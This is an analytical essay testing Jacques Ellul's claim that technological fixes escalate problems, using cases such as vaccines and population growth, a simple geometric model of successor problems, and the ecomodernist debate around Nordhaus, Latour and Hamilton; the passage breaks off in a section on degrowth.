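# Technological fixes that solved problems without triggering escalation

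## What the escalation claim says and what would count against it

A technological fix uses technology to solve a social problem with little or no change in how people behave. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) traces the term to 1965 and to Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) looked for inventions that would remove a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes, or at least make it easier to solve. For example, a safer car protects even drunk drivers, so it doesn't depend on persuading every driver to be careful, as a campaign would.

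Critics have long objected that such fixes create new problems. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most ambitious version of this objection in *The Technological Society*, published in France in 1954 and in a revised American edition in 1964. The escalation claim, which Ellul and many later writers hold, is that technical solutions create problems that need further technical solutions, so that the total burden grows.

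Some well-known episodes seem to contradict Ellul's escalation claim. Vaccination ended smallpox, industry replaced the CFCs that were destroying the ozone layer, and governments took lead out of petrol. None of these fixes obviously left the world with a bigger problem than the one it solved. Whether they are counterexamples depends on which version of the claim is being tested, because Ellul made more than one.

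### Technique is wider than technology

Ellul defines technique as all the methods, in any area of life, that people have reached by reasoning and that have "absolute efficiency" by the standards of their time. Machines are a small part of it. When an office buys a tabulating machine, the machine is technique, and so is the new system it needs for entering, grouping and totalling records. The term also covers armies, police forces, propaganda and schooling. *Technique and Control*, a recent study of Ellul's sociology, also includes the habit of mind behind these things, a preference for whatever is calculable and efficient.

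Weinberg drew the line differently, separating technology from "social engineering", by which he meant laws, moral appeals, education and organisation. Ellul would call much of this technique. The difference matters whenever a fix works only because a government enforces it. A critic of Weinberg can cite such a case as proof that technology alone was not enough. That argument would not work against Ellul, because he would count the inspectors, licences and reporting forms as technique, just like the chemistry.

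It also matters for Weinberg's best reply to his critics. In an exchange that Johnston describes, Weinberg told two sociologists that social fixes also have harmful and unforeseen side effects, and he thought social fixes had gone wrong more often than technological ones. This is a fair point against anyone who wants to replace devices with institutions, but it does little to answer Ellul, who expected trouble from both.

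Reason's review of *The Technological Society* criticized Ellul's wide definition, complaining of "an elastic term that means whatever Ellul chooses". This seems unfair to the definition, which is broad but clear enough, but the complaint has more force against the escalation claim. Nearly every successful fix leaves something behind, such as a laboratory, a register or a committee that meets twice a year. If all of these are treated as escalation, no outcome could count against Ellul. A fair test has to look at the burden, meaning the harm people suffer and the work of containing it, not the number of techniques.

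### From the kitchen sink to the river

The escalation claim rests on a passage about what Ellul calls self-augmentation, a growth of technique that nobody calculates, desires or chooses. He sums it up in two laws. The first is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation, and the second is that it tends to follow a geometric rather than an arithmetic progression. His reason for the second law is that a discovery in one branch affects several others, and that having more techniques creates more ways to combine them. A page later he moves from growth to problems, writing that technique "poses primarily technical problems which consequently can be resolved only by technique".

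Ellul's example is kitchen waste. Households install disposal units that wash rubbish down the sink to make housework easier. The rubbish reaches the rivers and pollutes them. People need those rivers for drinking water, so somebody must find a new way to purify them. Bacteria can destroy the organic matter, but they need a lot of oxygen. The next problem is how to put oxygen into a river, which Ellul leaves open.

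This causal chain is persuasive. It also shows that the burden shifts from a household, which is relieved of a small chore, to a whole river valley, which is left with an engineering problem. A bare statement of the claim hides that shift.

But Ellul gives no measure of the pollution beyond calling it enormous, so a reader cannot tell whether each problem in the chain is larger or smaller than the one before. He also doesn't consider that a town might ban the units and resume rubbish collection. His first law rules this out, because it allows technical progress to go backwards only when an entire society collapses. His argument depends mostly on this law, because without it people could leave the chain at any link.

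Ellul's other example on the same page is the large city, where a successful fix brings back the original problem at a larger scale instead of creating a new one. A city needs concentrated transport and traffic organisation, these allow it to grow, and the larger city needs more of them.

He returned to the subject in *The Technological System*, published in English in 1980, where he distinguished two ways one technique creates demand for another. Sometimes a technique can advance only with a material that does not exist in nature, so researchers set about inventing it. At other times a technique does damage that someone has to repair. In the examples he quotes, discarded wrappings force cities to build rubbish incinerators, and congestion in central Paris led to new highways and the housing estates of Sarcelles. In this way technology "nourishes itself with its own failures". Only the damage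 bears on the escalation claim, because a rising demand for new materials is growth in technique but not in itself a burden on anyone.

### Every fix, most fixes, or the whole

The strongest claim one could attribute to Ellul is that every fix escalates, and some of his phrasing suggests it. He writes in *The Technological System* that any technological intervention gives rise to problems and difficulties. *Technique and Control* similarly summarises him as saying that each successful application creates new problems that demand further solutions.

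One clear counterexample would refute this. It would have to be a fix that reduced a harm, kept it down, and did less damage than the harm it removed. It could still have side effects. Quite possibly every fix causes some new problem, and Ellul admits that the idea, put so baldly, is banal. But escalation does not follow from it, because the new problem may be trivial.

A more cautious claim is that most fixes escalate. The historian Thomas Hughes, whom Johnston quotes, said bluntly that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix." Even Weinberg came close to this view. He conceded that technological solutions to social problems "tend to be incomplete and metastable, to replace one ...". A metastable state lasts only until a large enough disturbance upsets it. His example was the hydrogen bomb, which he credited with keeping a peace he called terribly fragile.

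No single success can refute the claim that most fixes escalate. Refuting it would take a list of fixes chosen without regard to how they turned out, fewer than half of which had escalated. Smallpox, CFCs and lead come to mind because they went well, so they can't show how often fixes escalate. Neither can Ellul's disposal unit, which he picked because it went badly. The successes can show what success depends on, which gives some idea of how often to expect another.

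The escalation claim can also mean that the whole body of technique grows even if particular fixes do not escalate. This version is the closest to what Ellul wrote in *The Technological Society*, where he says that only the ensemble of techniques can progress without limit and that any one technique may run into barriers. *The Technological System* repeats this qualification and adds that when growth halts in one field, it resumes in another. Ellul would therefore not have seen a vaccine that eradicated its disease as a counterexample, since the researchers would have gone on to something else.

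A society that stayed intact while its total stock of technique levelled off or shrank would count against Ellul's first law, though it is hard to name a modern example. Even if the stock always grows, the burden may not, because new techniques also remove harms. To establish that the burden grows, Ellul would need to show that the harm technique causes, together with the work of containing it, rises faster than the harm it removes. The evidence against him would be an assessment of a whole society showing that the harm and containment work, minus the harm removed, fell over several decades.

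Ellul says in his preface that nobody can give a true and itemised account of the total effect of existing techniques. If he is right, neither he nor his critics can show whether that total is rising or falling.

He wrote that his forecast was a matter of probability and "may be proved false by events", of which he listed three: a general war, a refusal by growing numbers of people who had seen the threat to their freedom, and an intervention by God. A run of successful technical fixes is not among them, which is another sign that his main concern was the whole. Later readers most often take from him the claim about every fix, which is also the one that can be tested against individual cases.

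### Four questions for any fix

To compare cases as different as a virus and a fuel additive, we have to ask the same questions about each. The first is whether the harm fell and stayed down. It doesn't stay down in Ellul's growing city, where each improvement in transport brings the old problem back.

The next question is whether the fix caused a successor problem, and how large it was. A successor problem is a new harm caused by the fix, as distinct from what remains of the old harm. If a filter removes nine tenths of the poison from a town's water, the remaining tenth is part of the old problem, while the pile of used, poisonous filters outside the town is a successor problem. Critics of technology sometimes confuse the two, which makes partial successes look like failures.

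A third question is whether the effort needed to hold the harm down, in money, staff and materials, shrinks or grows over the years. The last question is whether the work can ever stop. Many solved problems return without upkeep, which means continuing work such as monitoring, enforcement or repeated treatment.

A fix is a bounded success if the original harm stays down and any successor problems are smaller than the problem solved. A bounded success can still need upkeep, as when a town repaints its iron bridge every ten years. On a treadmill, fixes must be replaced repeatedly just to hold the harm where it is. The town would be on a treadmill if each kind of paint stopped working after ten years and it had to find a new kind to keep the rust from spreading.

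Judged by these questions, the disposal unit is a case of escalation, at least as Ellul tells it. It removed the chore but polluted rivers, the effort spread from the kitchen to the waterworks, and that work must continue as long as people use the units. This judgment depends heavily on how large the river problem was, though, and the only evidence for that is one adjective in Ellul's account.

### How large may the successor be?

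A little arithmetic shows why size matters so much. The model is only an illustration, and Ellul and Weinberg use nothing like it. Let the initial problem have size H, and let each fix remove the problem in front of it but leave a successor r times as large. The total burden over the whole chain is then

H + rH + r²H + r³H + …

If r is below 1, the terms shrink and the total settles at H/(1−r). This is because multiplying the whole series by r gives the same series without its first term, H, so the total minus r times the total equals H. If r is 1 or more, the terms never shrink and the total grows without limit.

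Here are five rounds of fixing, starting from a problem of size 100.

| Fixes made | Newest problem, r = 0.2 | Total so far, r = 0.2 | Newest problem, r = 1.1 | Total so far, r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 120 | 110 | 210 |
| 2 | 4 | 124 | 121 | 331 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 124.8 | 133.1 | 464.1 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 124.96 | 146.4 | 610.5 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 124.99 | 161.1 | 771.6 |

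With r at 0.2, each of the five fixes causes a new problem, but the total never passes 125. Someone who complained after each round that the fix had created a new problem would be right, but would be wrong to conclude that the problems were escalating. With r at 1.1, the total after five fixes is nearly eight times the original problem. Each new problem is only a tenth larger than the one before it, so a person who lived through a single round might not notice the growth.

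Both columns of newest problems are geometric progressions. A geometric progression can shrink as well as grow, so the wording of Ellul's second law cannot by itself settle whether problems escalate.

Even when r is below 1, the later problems add up to less than the first one only if r is below one half. At 0.9, the total comes to ten times the original problem. At exactly 1, the newest problem is always as large as the first, so the work is constant and gains nothing, as on the treadmill.

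The model is crude. It gives each fix one successor, keeps r the same in every round, and measures everything on one scale, although a dirty river and a clean kitchen have no obvious common unit. It also leaves out upkeep. Suppose a fix has no successor but needs upkeep that adds a small burden u every year. After t years the total is H + ut, which also grows without limit, but much more slowly. The upkeep may be well worth continuing forever, but if it stops, the original problem can return at full size.

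## The case that fixes lead to further fixes

In the model above, the outcome depends on whether each new problem is larger or smaller than the one it replaces. Ellul thought it was larger, and argued this at length in *The Technological Bluff*, a book from the late 1980s. There he calls technique ambivalent, meaning that its good and bad effects occur together, whatever its users intend.

The argument consists of four claims: all technical progress involves some loss, it raises more and greater problems than it solves at each stage, its harms are inseparable from its benefits, and it has many effects that nobody foresees. Only the second is a claim about escalation.

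Ellul counts the good things a technique destroys as part of its price, in addition to the money. When trucks began to cross the Sahara, the Tuareg lost the caravan trade that had been a main source of their wealth. Machines spared factory workers heavy labour, but the new pace of work wore out their nerves. Tranquillisers let workers carry on, but Ellul thought this only led to a worse crisis later.

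His best example of a harm tied to a benefit is smoke cleaning, which clearly led to a successor problem. American plants cleaned their smoke by removing certain solids. Those solids had been stopping the rest of the emissions from forming acids, so the cleaner smoke produced acid rain, which fell on crops and houses.

Some harms take decades to appear. Ellul says that farmers who cleared forests for cotton and maize could not have known that the roots would break up the soil. After thirty or forty years the land turned to dust, and the wind blew it away down to the rock.

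### What Ellul concedes

Ellul writes that people can eliminate a difficulty if they decide to deal with it and put enough staff and money into it. He wasn't unduly worried even about pollution or pesticide poisoning, because he expected researchers to find answers. The "bluff" of his title is the way politicians, the media and technicians talk about technique, praising its successes and hiding its drawbacks. He thought opposing technique was as absurd as opposing an avalanche.

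In one of these concessions, Ellul cites a surgeon's remark that an operation replaces one infirmity with another, and he grants that the new infirmity is less serious. He doesn't seem to notice how much this concedes. In the model, it means that r is below 1, so a chain of such fixes settles down. Ellul therefore needs a reason to think that most technique is unlike surgery.

He gives three large historical examples: the misery of the industrial working class, the damage to the natural environment, and overpopulation. The early factories, for example, met mostly non-urgent needs, but they created an uprooted class of workers whose condition became, he says, the main problem of Western society in the nineteenth century.

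### Why a single success would not persuade him

If a fix works and nobody can find anything wrong with it, Ellul would say the harm may be falling on somebody else. A chief engineer at one of the most polluting factories in France told him that cows grazing nearby sometimes died, and that compensating the farmers was much cheaper than installing better pollution controls.

The harm may also appear later, when the product is already in wide use. From 1941 to 1951, Ellul writes, people claimed that the insecticide DDT did no harm to warm-blooded animals. The first alarm came in 1951, and the United States did not strictly control DDT until 1969.

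Or the harm may be of a different kind from the gain, so anyone who counts only deaths or tonnes will miss it. Ellul warns against trying to weigh the two exactly, because they "are of different types and cannot be compared".

This last point damages Ellul's own case. If nobody can compare the gains with the losses, nobody can say that technique raises greater problems than it solves. He writes that we can never affirm or deny that there has been real progress, let alone quantify it, but on the next page he begins a section whose heading includes "more and greater problems". He could retreat to the view that every gain brings some loss, which is hard to dispute but isn't escalation. Or he could allow rough comparisons, in which case individual cases would count as evidence.

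### Vaccines and overpopulation

Overpopulation is the hardest of Ellul's examples, because almost nobody would give up the techniques he blames for it. Vaccines, hygiene and the control of epidemics kept more people alive, especially infants, so the population grew. Nobody had misused these techniques, so Ellul takes the case as proof that good techniques and bad ones are hard to tell apart.

He then argues that every solution is either unworkable or ruinous. Doubling the area of cultivated land would take thirty-five years, by which time the population would also have doubled, leaving twice as many undernourished people. Hungry people often refuse artificial foods that conflict with their customs and beliefs, and free food from abroad ruins local farmers. Getting people to have fewer children would take either a moral revolution or a dictatorship with the power to sterilise them. Even if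 this succeeded, a sudden halt in population growth would bring psychological and social disasters.

Ellul is right about how the growth began. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* describes the same beginning as part of the demographic transition. Deaths fall first, especially among infants and children, while families stay large, so the population grows fast. Then births fall too, and growth slows until it stops or reverses. Ellul leaves out this fall in births, except as something that only drastic measures could achieve.

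The world had 5 billion people in 1987 and 8 billion in 2022, according to the statistics site Our World in Data. The population therefore grew by 60 percent over roughly the thirty-five years in which Ellul expected it to double, and the UN projects that it will reach 10 billion in 2061. A population has to grow by about 2 percent a year to double in thirty-five years. The world's population did grow that fast in the 1960s, but Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* dates the peak to 1963 and shows the rate below 1 percent by 2020. Ellul may have overestimated growth because his chapter develops an article he had published in 1965, when a doubling in thirty-five years was a fair extrapolation.

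Growth slowed because the average number of births per woman fell from 3.31 in 1990 to 2.25 in 2024. An average of about 2.1 keeps a population steady in the long run. The UN Population Division expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent in its projections a decade earlier.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak much sooner, in 2056, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). In the abstract of their paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they estimate that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility.

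Ellul's forecast still fits some places. The UN expects the populations of nine countries and areas, including Angola, Niger and Somalia, to double between 2024 and 2054, faster than he predicted for the world. Past growth has also left the world with so many young people that their future children account for most of the increase expected by 2054, even though families are getting smaller.

Hunger has not followed Ellul's forecast either, as far as one can tell from the figures. About 645 million people, or 7.8 percent of humanity, went hungry in 2025, according to WHO's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026). If that were double the number in 1987, only 6 or 7 percent of people would have been hungry then, a smaller share than today. Nothing he wrote suggests he thought hunger was that rare. Hunger is most common in Africa, where it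 affects one person in five and the population is growing rapidly.

So vaccines and hygiene did create a very large new problem, population growth, but worldwide that problem is shrinking. Whether it was ever larger than the problem they solved depends on how one counts the people who survived. Ellul counts them largely as a burden. He says that the infants saved by medicine will always be fragile or disabled, and that people now live longer but diminished lives. Global life expectancy has risen by 8.4 years since 1995, to 73.3. That doesn't measure health directly, but one would not expect it in a population growing steadily frailer. Anyone who considers the growth worse than the deaths has to believe that the world would have been better off if those children had died, and Ellul never defends that view.

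### Rebuttal or further technique?

A defender of Ellul can reply that the world escaped trouble by using more technique. Contraceptives, family-planning clinics, new crop varieties and fertiliser factories all fit his definition of technique, and he had predicted that technical problems would call for technical answers. But this shows only that the number of techniques grew, and the burden may not have grown with it.

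Ellul had evidence of harm from changes in farming. The green revolution spread high-yielding crops in poorer countries, but its new rice varieties carried parasites that devastated the traditional ones. The new varieties also needed a lot of water and fertiliser, and the fertiliser polluted lakes and groundwater. Insects became more resistant and more fertile in response to pesticides, so farmers could not stop spraying. Farmers are on a treadmill if they also need a new pesticide whenever the old one fails.

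The continuing need for fertiliser is upkeep, but it still leaves food supplies vulnerable to disruption. After the 2026 conflict in the Middle East raised energy and fertiliser prices, UN agencies estimated that 510 to 520 million people could be hungry in 2030, up to 17 million more than the 503 million expected without the conflict. That increase would be serious, though far smaller than the famine Ellul expected.

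His case against contraception is weaker. He says it is "plain" that the pill caused an explosion of venereal disease, but he gives no figures and says the public can't see the connection because the effect is diffuse.

Contraception may not be the main reason families got smaller. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to 236 countries and found a country-specific downward trend in 219 of them. They argue that none of the usual explanations fits the pattern, and conjecture that modern life is the cause because it makes a third child expensive and childlessness easy. Marginal Revolution adds that birth control may still have had a delayed effect.

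If modern life caused the fall in births, Ellul was partly right that only a deep change in values would bring it about. But most countries did not need the dictatorship he feared. China coerced couples under its one-child policy, yet births have also fallen in countries that left the choice to parents.

The next step fits Ellul's argument better. The UN expects people aged 65 and over to outnumber children under 18 by the late 2070s. Vaccines led to crowding, smaller families eased the crowding but led to ageing, and the UN now advises ageing countries to consider automation to keep up productivity with fewer young workers.

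Researchers disagree about how much harm ageing will do. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* warns that countries may grow old before they grow rich, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect slow economic growth. Nater (2026), in *Experts* for the campaign group Population Connection, reports that the demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz argue that low fertility may bring economic benefits. Even if the pessimists are right, paying for pensions in a rich and long-lived society seems a much smaller problem than losing a large share of one's children. If so, each later problem in this chain has been smaller than the first, which is the opposite of what Ellul claimed.

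### Treating symptoms

Ellul's successors Michael and Joyce Huesemann discuss counter-technologies, which people use against the harmful effects of earlier technologies, in *In Search of Solutions I*, a chapter of their book *Techno-Fix*. They argue that technological solutions to social problems are often ineffective because they generally address symptoms rather than causes.

The Conversation's *Why tech fixes, even when they're green, can make matters worse* gives the example of geoengineering, which means intervening in the climate on a planetary scale to offset global warming. If carbon dioxide emissions continue unchecked, the oceans become more acidic. One proposed remedy is to tip billions of tonnes of lime into the sea, which would also damage ecosystems. Jonathan Rosenberg, a social scientist at the Illinois Institute of Technology, concludes more generally that the unintended consequences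 of techno-fixes will "inspire calls for additional techno-fixes".

This argument mixes two different failings. Ocean acidification comes from the same carbon dioxide that warms the planet, so cooling the planet by other means would not have caused it. It is part of the original problem that the fix did not address, and it would become a successor problem only to the extent that geoengineering led governments to emit more than they otherwise would. The damage done by the lime, however, would be a new harm caused by a fix.

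The difference matters because treating a symptom doesn't have to make anything worse. A painkiller leaves a bad tooth as it was. Usually, though, the treatment has to continue, as the population case shows. Higher yields relieved hunger, a symptom of rapid population growth, but farmers must keep supplying the fertiliser every season. Smaller families slowed the growth itself. The Huesemanns' objection is therefore a good reason to expect upkeep, but it doesn't establish that the total burden rises.

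### Can anything count against the claim?

In *Techno-Fix* the Huesemanns also argue that unintended consequences are unavoidable and unpredictable. No evidence could refute this claim if it is combined with Ellul's view that harms can be of any kind, fall on anyone and appear at any time. Any visible side effect would confirm it, and if a fix had none, a proponent could still say that one would appear later.

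Ellul counted rapid population growth as a disaster caused by technique, and he also warned of disasters if growth suddenly stopped. A critic who counts both should say what rate of growth would have been acceptable, because otherwise technique can be blamed for any outcome.

The best reply for a defender of the claim is that a fix's harms really can stay hidden for years. DDT seemed safe for ten years, and the damage to the soil took thirty or forty to show. Anyone who declared success after five years in either case would have been wrong, so an early absence of harm is weak evidence of safety. But this evidence gets stronger with time. If harms typically surface within forty years, each decade without harm should make us more confident in a fix, and a fix used for a century without serious damage is evidence against the claim.

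This reply works only if the defender says in advance which kinds of harm to look for and how long to wait. Ellul came close to doing so when he wrote that listing the disasters shows that "each time the problem raised is more difficult and the remedy more costly". One could test this claimed trend by choosing a problem, following the fixes in order and checking whether each remedy costs more than the last.

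He also risked being wrong. He predicted when the world's population would double, and missed the date. He asked whether anyone could conceive of stopping the manufacture of aerosols, given the size of the industry behind them, but the industry kept making spray cans and replaced the gas in them.

A defender might treat the claim as advice about risk rather than a forecast. Ellul says it is wiser not to begin a venture that carries a considerable potential risk, even one that nobody can normally foresee. But any choice, including doing nothing, could carry a risk that nobody can foresee. Following this rule with vaccines would have avoided the population growth, but the children whom vaccines saved would have died.

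## The ecomodernist case for technological fixes

Ecomodernists reject Ellul's advice to avoid ventures with unforeseeable risks. They would usually go ahead and deal with the consequences later, because they expect those consequences to be easier to live with than the original problem. The movement developed around the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank founded by Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger. Both were among the eighteen signatories of *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), by Asafu-Adjaye, Blomqvist and colleagues.

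*An Ecomodernist Manifesto* argues that technology has made people less dependent on nature, and that this is how they have thrived while badly damaging it. Average life expectancy rose from 30 to 70 years over two centuries. But people now use about half of the planet's ice-free land, and many populations of mammals, birds and amphibians have more than halved in forty years.

*An Ecomodernist Manifesto* also argues that people's dependence on nature causes much of the damage to it. People who cook with firewood and charcoal degrade forests, and people who live on wild meat hunt animals until none are left nearby. People with simple tools also did such damage in the past. A population of at most two million killed off most large mammal species in prehistoric North America, and as much as three quarters of all deforestation worldwide happened before the Industrial Revolution.

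Ecomodernists conclude that people should farm, build and produce energy more intensively, on less land, and leave the rest alone. Sometimes this means substitution, or replacing a harmful substance or device with another that does the same job, such as using modern fuels instead of charcoal. It can also mean getting more from the same resource, as when higher yields let farmers grow enough food without clearing forest.

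Finally, the signatories expect demand to level off as populations stop growing and rich people, who eventually don't want much more meat or timber, spend their money on services. They think total environmental harm can then peak and decline this century while people grow richer. But they expect energy use to keep rising for most of the century, so their plan depends on a clean supply, which they hope to get from new kinds of nuclear power and better solar cells.

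Ecomodernists don't think any of this is inevitable. They want governments to pay for research, subsidise new technologies and regulate hazards. They also want a conservation movement, because unneeded farmland becomes wilderness only if people decide that it should.

### Relative and absolute decoupling

The key term in this argument is decoupling. Relative decoupling means that environmental harm grows more slowly than the economy, and absolute decoupling means that harm falls while the economy grows.

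Total harm equals economic output multiplied by harm per unit of output. If output grows by 3 percent a year and harm per unit falls by 2 percent a year, total harm still rises by almost 1 percent a year (1.03 × 0.98 ≈ 1.009). If harm per unit instead falls by 5 percent a year, total harm falls by about 2 percent a year (1.03 × 0.95 ≈ 0.979).

| Year | Output | Total harm, relative decoupling | Total harm, absolute decoupling |
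|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 134 | 110 | 80 |
| 20 | 181 | 121 | 65 |

At this rate of growth, harm per unit has to fall by more than 2.9 percent a year for total harm to fall. In the relative case, technology improves every year and cuts harm per unit by a third over twenty years, but total harm still rises. A drop in harm per person or per dollar therefore doesn't show that total harm is falling.

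### What the figures show

The best-known figure in the Manifesto is that the land needed to grow crops and animal feed for an average person halved in the half-century from the mid-1960s. The world's population rose from about 3.3 billion to about 7.4 billion over the same period, so the total land needed grew by about 10 percent. This is a remarkable achievement, since farmers would otherwise have needed more than twice as much land as in the mid-1960s, but it is only relative decoupling because the total still rose.

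The water needed for an average diet fell by nearly a quarter, but this figure is also per person. Rich countries use much less nitrogen per unit of production, but Asafu-Adjaye and colleagues acknowledge that total nitrogen pollution is still rising. They also say that countries have been lowering the carbon intensity of their economies for about three centuries, while carbon dioxide in the atmosphere kept increasing.

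Their examples of absolute decline mostly concern forests. The area of production forest worldwide shrank by 50 million hectares in twenty years, and New England, which was about half forested at the end of the nineteenth century, is now about 80 percent forested. The New England example is weaker than it looks, because a region can regrow its forests by buying food and timber from elsewhere. The signatories concede that rich city-dwellers have placed greater demands on distant ecosystems.

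The population forecast in *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* has held up best. The manifesto called a peak this century "very possible" when the UN still thought it unlikely, and the UN has since come to agree. It dated the fastest population growth about a decade too late, but this doesn't affect its argument.

Progress on carbon has been worse. Nordhaus wrote in The New Atlantis in 2021 that global emissions had probably peaked in 2019, but fossil-fuel emissions passed their 2019 level within a few years and set another record in 2025. The world economy has therefore not achieved absolute decoupling from carbon emissions, the pollutant that matters most to the ecomodernists' plan.

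Ecomodernists also admit that modernisation is "double-edged", because fossil fuels, synthetic fertilisers and modern transport made larger populations and higher consumption possible. Ellul could have made the same point, and he would have asked why the next round of technology should turn out differently.

### Latour and Frankenstein's real crime

In *Love Your Monsters* (2012), an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, the French sociologist Bruno Latour argues that we repeat Frankenstein's mistake with our technologies. We invent them, neglect them, and then blame them for what follows. Latour points out that the creature in Mary Shelley's novel was not born wicked, but turned to crime because its maker fled the laboratory in horror and left it alone. Most people remember the novel as a warning against creating monsters.

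Latour argues that every new technology ties people to more things that need attention. Modern people believe that science and technology are freeing them from nature, so each unwanted consequence shocks them. If they understood their growing ties, he argues, they would regard side effects as "quite normal", and the proper response would be to look after them. Even in national parks, the people who protect the land have to intervene more and more, in ever finer detail, to keep it looking natural.

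Latour reinterprets the precautionary principle along the same lines, to mean that people may act without certainty but must then follow the consequences all the way through. Its opponents and many of its supporters take it to mean that nobody should act until a technology is proved safe. Waiting for certainty has its own dangers, as in France in the 1980s, when hundreds of patients received blood contaminated with the AIDS virus while officials waited for the experts to agree.

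So Latour accepts that fixes create new problems, and he doesn't regard them as a defeat, any more than a parent regards a child's needs as proof that having the child was a mistake. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a side effect as proof that a fix has failed. It is a weaker reply to Ellul, because Latour expects the entanglements to grow in number and scale, and never says whether people will be able to keep up with the work of caring for them. Children need less care as they grow up, but his essay would also fit a treadmill, in which a technology needed more care every year.

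Latour also did not think the ecomodernists had understood him. Three years later, at a Breakthrough Institute meeting on the Manifesto, he compared ecomodernism to an electronic cigarette, a high-tech product that lets an addict carry on as before. In *Fifty Shades of Green* (2015), the text of that talk, he also doubts that people had fully grasped "love your monsters". His complaint is fair, because decoupling promises to separate people from nature, and his earlier essay had argued that such a separation was never possible.

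### Better problems

Nordhaus and Shellenberger's essay *Evolve* (2011) describes the floodgates that Italy was building to protect Venice from the sea, and argues that Venetians have always had to save their city by rebuilding it. Each rescue has unintended consequences that require another rescue. Going further than Latour, they expect this cycle to continue across the whole planet for as long as people live on it.

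Nordhaus and Shellenberger write that the solution to technology's unintended consequences "has always been more technology", which is very close to Ellul's claim that technique creates problems only technique can solve. Both sides agree that fixes create problems, that people will respond with further fixes, and that the process has no natural end.

Ellul and the ecomodernists disagree about whether each new problem is worse than the last. Ellul says that each is harder and costs more to remedy. Nordhaus and Shellenberger say that the new problems will "largely be better than the old ones", just as obesity is a better problem to have than hunger. In the earlier model, r would be above 1 for Ellul and below 1 for the ecomodernists.

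Nordhaus applied this idea to a difficult case when he reviewed Elizabeth Kolbert's book *Under a White Sky* for The New Atlantis. At the end of the nineteenth century, Chicago dug a canal that reversed its river to keep sewage out of Lake Michigan. In the 1960s, wildlife officials in Arkansas introduced Asian carp to control water weeds without chemicals. The carp spread through the Mississippi basin, and Chicago now has to electrify the canal to keep them out of the lake. Kolbert presents this as a story of control leading to more control. Nordhaus replies that most Chicagoans would probably rather have carp in the lake than open sewers in their streets.

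Nordhaus is surely right about the Chicagoans. The city must pay to maintain the current in the canal indefinitely, but that is a small burden compared with the sewage. However, he says that new problems are almost always better "at least for humans", and the native fish of the Mississippi have to live with the carp while gaining nothing from the sewers. Whether the total burden fell depends partly on how much one cares about fish, and Nordhaus, who calls saving rare species an aesthetic commitment, cares about them less than Kolbert does.

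The other weakness is that "almost always" rests on a handful of examples, as Ellul's opposite claim does. Climate change may also be an exception large enough to outweigh many small successes. *Evolve* calls a hotter world a better problem than a world without electricity. That may be true, but the comparison leaves out electricity from cleaner sources, which *Evolve* also recommends.

Nordhaus has since become less worried about the climate, as he acknowledges in the Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist*. In their 2007 book *Break Through*, he and Shellenberger predicted that burning coal and oil at current rates for fifty years would destroy the Amazon and set off wars over basic resources. According to *Getting climate risk wrong*, a post on the blog And Then There's Physics, he changed his view because the world once seemed to be heading for about 5°C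 of warming and now seems to be heading for about 3°C. The blogger doubts that Nordhaus was ever much of a catastrophist. Either way, the change makes his position more consistent, because it is easier to describe climate change as a better problem if it is milder.

In *Breakthrough Journal Is Now The Ecomodernist* (2025), Nordhaus, Trembath and Smith restate the ecomodernist case with more modest claims about what technology can do. They write that technology gives people more and better choices but not wisdom, which has to come from debate and democracy. Nordhaus is still basically optimistic in *Could AI Save the Planet?* (2026), where he argues that the rush to build data centres, which many people oppose on environmental grounds, is an opportunity for the electricity grid and for clean technology.

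### Is politics missing?

The Australian ethicist Clive Hamilton attacked the Manifesto within days of its publication. Hamilton's *The Technofix Is In* argues that the Manifesto relies on faith in inventions instead of explaining who has blocked action on climate change. The Manifesto does not mention oil companies, lobbyists or campaign money. Hamilton says the technology to cut emissions sharply had existed for years and would have cost little to use, with a loss of 0.06 percentage points of growth a year according to one summary of the UN climate panel's work. He thought the advanced nuclear plants the signatories were waiting for might take twenty years to arrive and forty to make a real difference.

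In Works in Progress' *Ted Nordhaus on ecomodernism* (2021), Nordhaus argues that innovation has always involved politics. Governments pay for research and the first expensive installations, and companies learn to make a technology cheaper by building it. He says he and his colleagues always wanted public policy to support this process, and doubted only whether taxes and regulations could decarbonise the world with the technology then available.

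This answers the charge that ecomodernists have no policies, but not Hamilton's point about power. A company that profits from a harmful product has a reason to resist any replacement, however good. Hamilton had made the point more vividly in *Love Your Scapegoats*, a reply to Latour that rewrites the novel so that Frankenstein is only an assistant. Loving the monster doesn't help in this version, because its real creator, Frankenstein's professor, stays in the laboratory, delighted with it, and controls it to gain power.

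Hamilton's worry about faith in technology has some recent support. Ball (2026), in *"Tech Optimism" Vs. Realistic Hope*, describes a survey of more than 9,000 scientists in 115 countries. Each one-unit increase in techno-optimism was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in civic action on climate change. The association is modest, and the causation could be reversed, since people who don't want to act may find optimism convenient.

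### Fast enough and wide enough?

Degrowth economists want rich countries to plan a reduction in material production and consumption. They doubt that absolute decoupling can happen quickly enough, and US figures support that doubt. In *Post-environmentalism*, the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis and his co-author Sam Bliss report that US carbon dioxide emissions fell by 7 percent between 2008 and 2014, mostly because of the recession. They compare this decline, about 1.2 percent a year, with the 8 to 10 percent a year that one estimate required for an even chance of staying below 2°C of warming.

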